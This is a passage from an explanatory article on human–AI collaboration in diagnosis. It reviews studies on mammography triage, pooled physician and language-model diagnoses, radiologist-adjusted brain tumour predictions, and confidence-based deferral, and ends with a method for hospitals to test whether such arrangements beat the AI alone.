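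One calculation from PRAIM comes close to testing part of that question. When radiologists in the AI group read the scans that the AI had tagged normal, they recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven across all their scans. If nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. This would be deferral, with the AI deciding more than half of the cases. But it would have missed those 20 cancers, and the study had not yet followed the women long enough to count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

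### Pooling independent diagnoses

With sorting and late alerts, a person still has to respond to the AI. Pooling avoids this by collecting the person's and the AI's opinions separately and combining them with a formula. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, across 2,133 written cases. The physicians had not seen the models' answers.

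Each diagnosis scores points for its place on a list, with one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The formula multiplies these points by a weight that reflects how accurate the source was on other cases, then adds up the results for each diagnosis. Suppose a model has a weight of 1.2 and a physician has a weight of 1. The model lists a blood clot first and pneumonia second, and the physician lists only pneumonia. Pneumonia scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and the clot scores 1.2, so the pooled answer is pneumonia, although the more accurate source ranked the clot first.

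Adding one or more physicians improved the results of the individual models and of all five combined, even though the five together outperformed 85% of physicians. This complementarity was possible because the models and physicians made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those.

Physicians could therefore supply a missing diagnosis in at least a tenth of all cases. That share will shrink if newer models miss fewer diagnoses. Pooling also saves no time, since a physician has to work through every case. Somebody had already gathered the facts for these cases. A physician's wrong suggestion also does less harm on a list of five, where it only takes up a place, than in a yes-or-no decision, where it can replace a correct answer.

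### A radiologist who advises the AI

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, compared the usual arrangement with its reverse. Some brain tumours light up on MRI after an injection of a contrast agent, which not every patient can safely have. Eleven radiologists each predicted from 100 scans taken without contrast whether any tumour would light up with it. Later the same week, they judged the scans again, this time with an AI's prediction. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity.

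| Who decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's prediction | 74.3% |
| AI alone | 82.4% |
| AI adjusted by the radiologist's opinion | 84.1% |

Software combined the AI's predictions with answers and confidence ratings that the radiologists had recorded without interacting with the AI, giving weight to the radiologist where the AI was uncertain. The researchers chose the software's settings using some cases and tested them on others. Combining the predictions and answers raised specificity from the AI's 72.7% to 77.9% and lowered sensitivity by one percentage point.

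Ruffle and colleagues conclude that patients may benefit most when a human supports the AI. Their results are better evidence for letting the AI make the final decision on this task than for adding the radiologist's support, because the confidence intervals for the last two rows largely overlap. If the small gain from that support is real, the arrangement could still be efficient, since a hospital would need a radiologist's opinion only on the uncertain scans.

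### When confidence doesn't reveal the errors

Deferral and this form of advice both use the AI's uncertainty to decide when a person's opinion should count. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* how little can be gained if that signal is poor. They tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants on tasks that included answering science questions, working with long documents and spotting deception. On the 952 test questions used to compare ways of combining answers, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

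People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A rule that chose the human answer on all of these would have scored about 78%, so the actual rule achieved roughly a twentieth of the possible gain. The AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception questions it predicted correctness no better than chance. The rules therefore used the AI's answer almost every time.

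Two forms of assistance didn't solve the problem. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI scored 37.7% on its own, so they led it by less than one question out of 122. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

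In the second, the AI split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. This helped with searching for facts and long documents but not with detecting deception. For example, when given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening, so people were not asked whether the other party was being deceptive.

The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is well behind current models. Xu and colleagues also found that people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI at noticing technical threats. A rule based on the type of problem might therefore work where one based on confidence did not.

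### What would count as failure

A disappointing trial shows at most that one arrangement failed, and it may have missed a real gain. The study by Xu and colleagues, for example, had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one it observed. Before concluding that redesign has failed for a task, a hospital should decide how large a gain would justify the staff's time, counting serious errors more heavily than minor ones.

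The hospital can then have its own doctors judge a large set of cases without the AI and measure the share of cases in which they are right and the AI is wrong. If this share is smaller than the gain the hospital needs, no rule for choosing between the doctor's answer and the AI's can achieve that gain. A doctor who looks again after seeing the AI's answer might still find something that both had missed, so the hospital should test shared reading too.

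If enough of the AI's errors are correctable, the hospital can choose the most promising arrangement on one set of cases and compare it with the AI alone in a trial on new ones. Suppose the arrangement needs to prevent at least five errors per 1,000 cases, and the trial estimates that it prevents one. If the confidence interval runs from two extra errors to four prevented, the arrangement has failed. If it runs from eight extra errors to ten prevented, the question is still open. Redesign has failed for the task, at least for now, when every practical arrangement has either failed such a trial or had too few correctable errors to meet the target. The hospital would need to retest a successful arrangement after each major update to the AI, because the new version may no longer make the errors that people were correcting.
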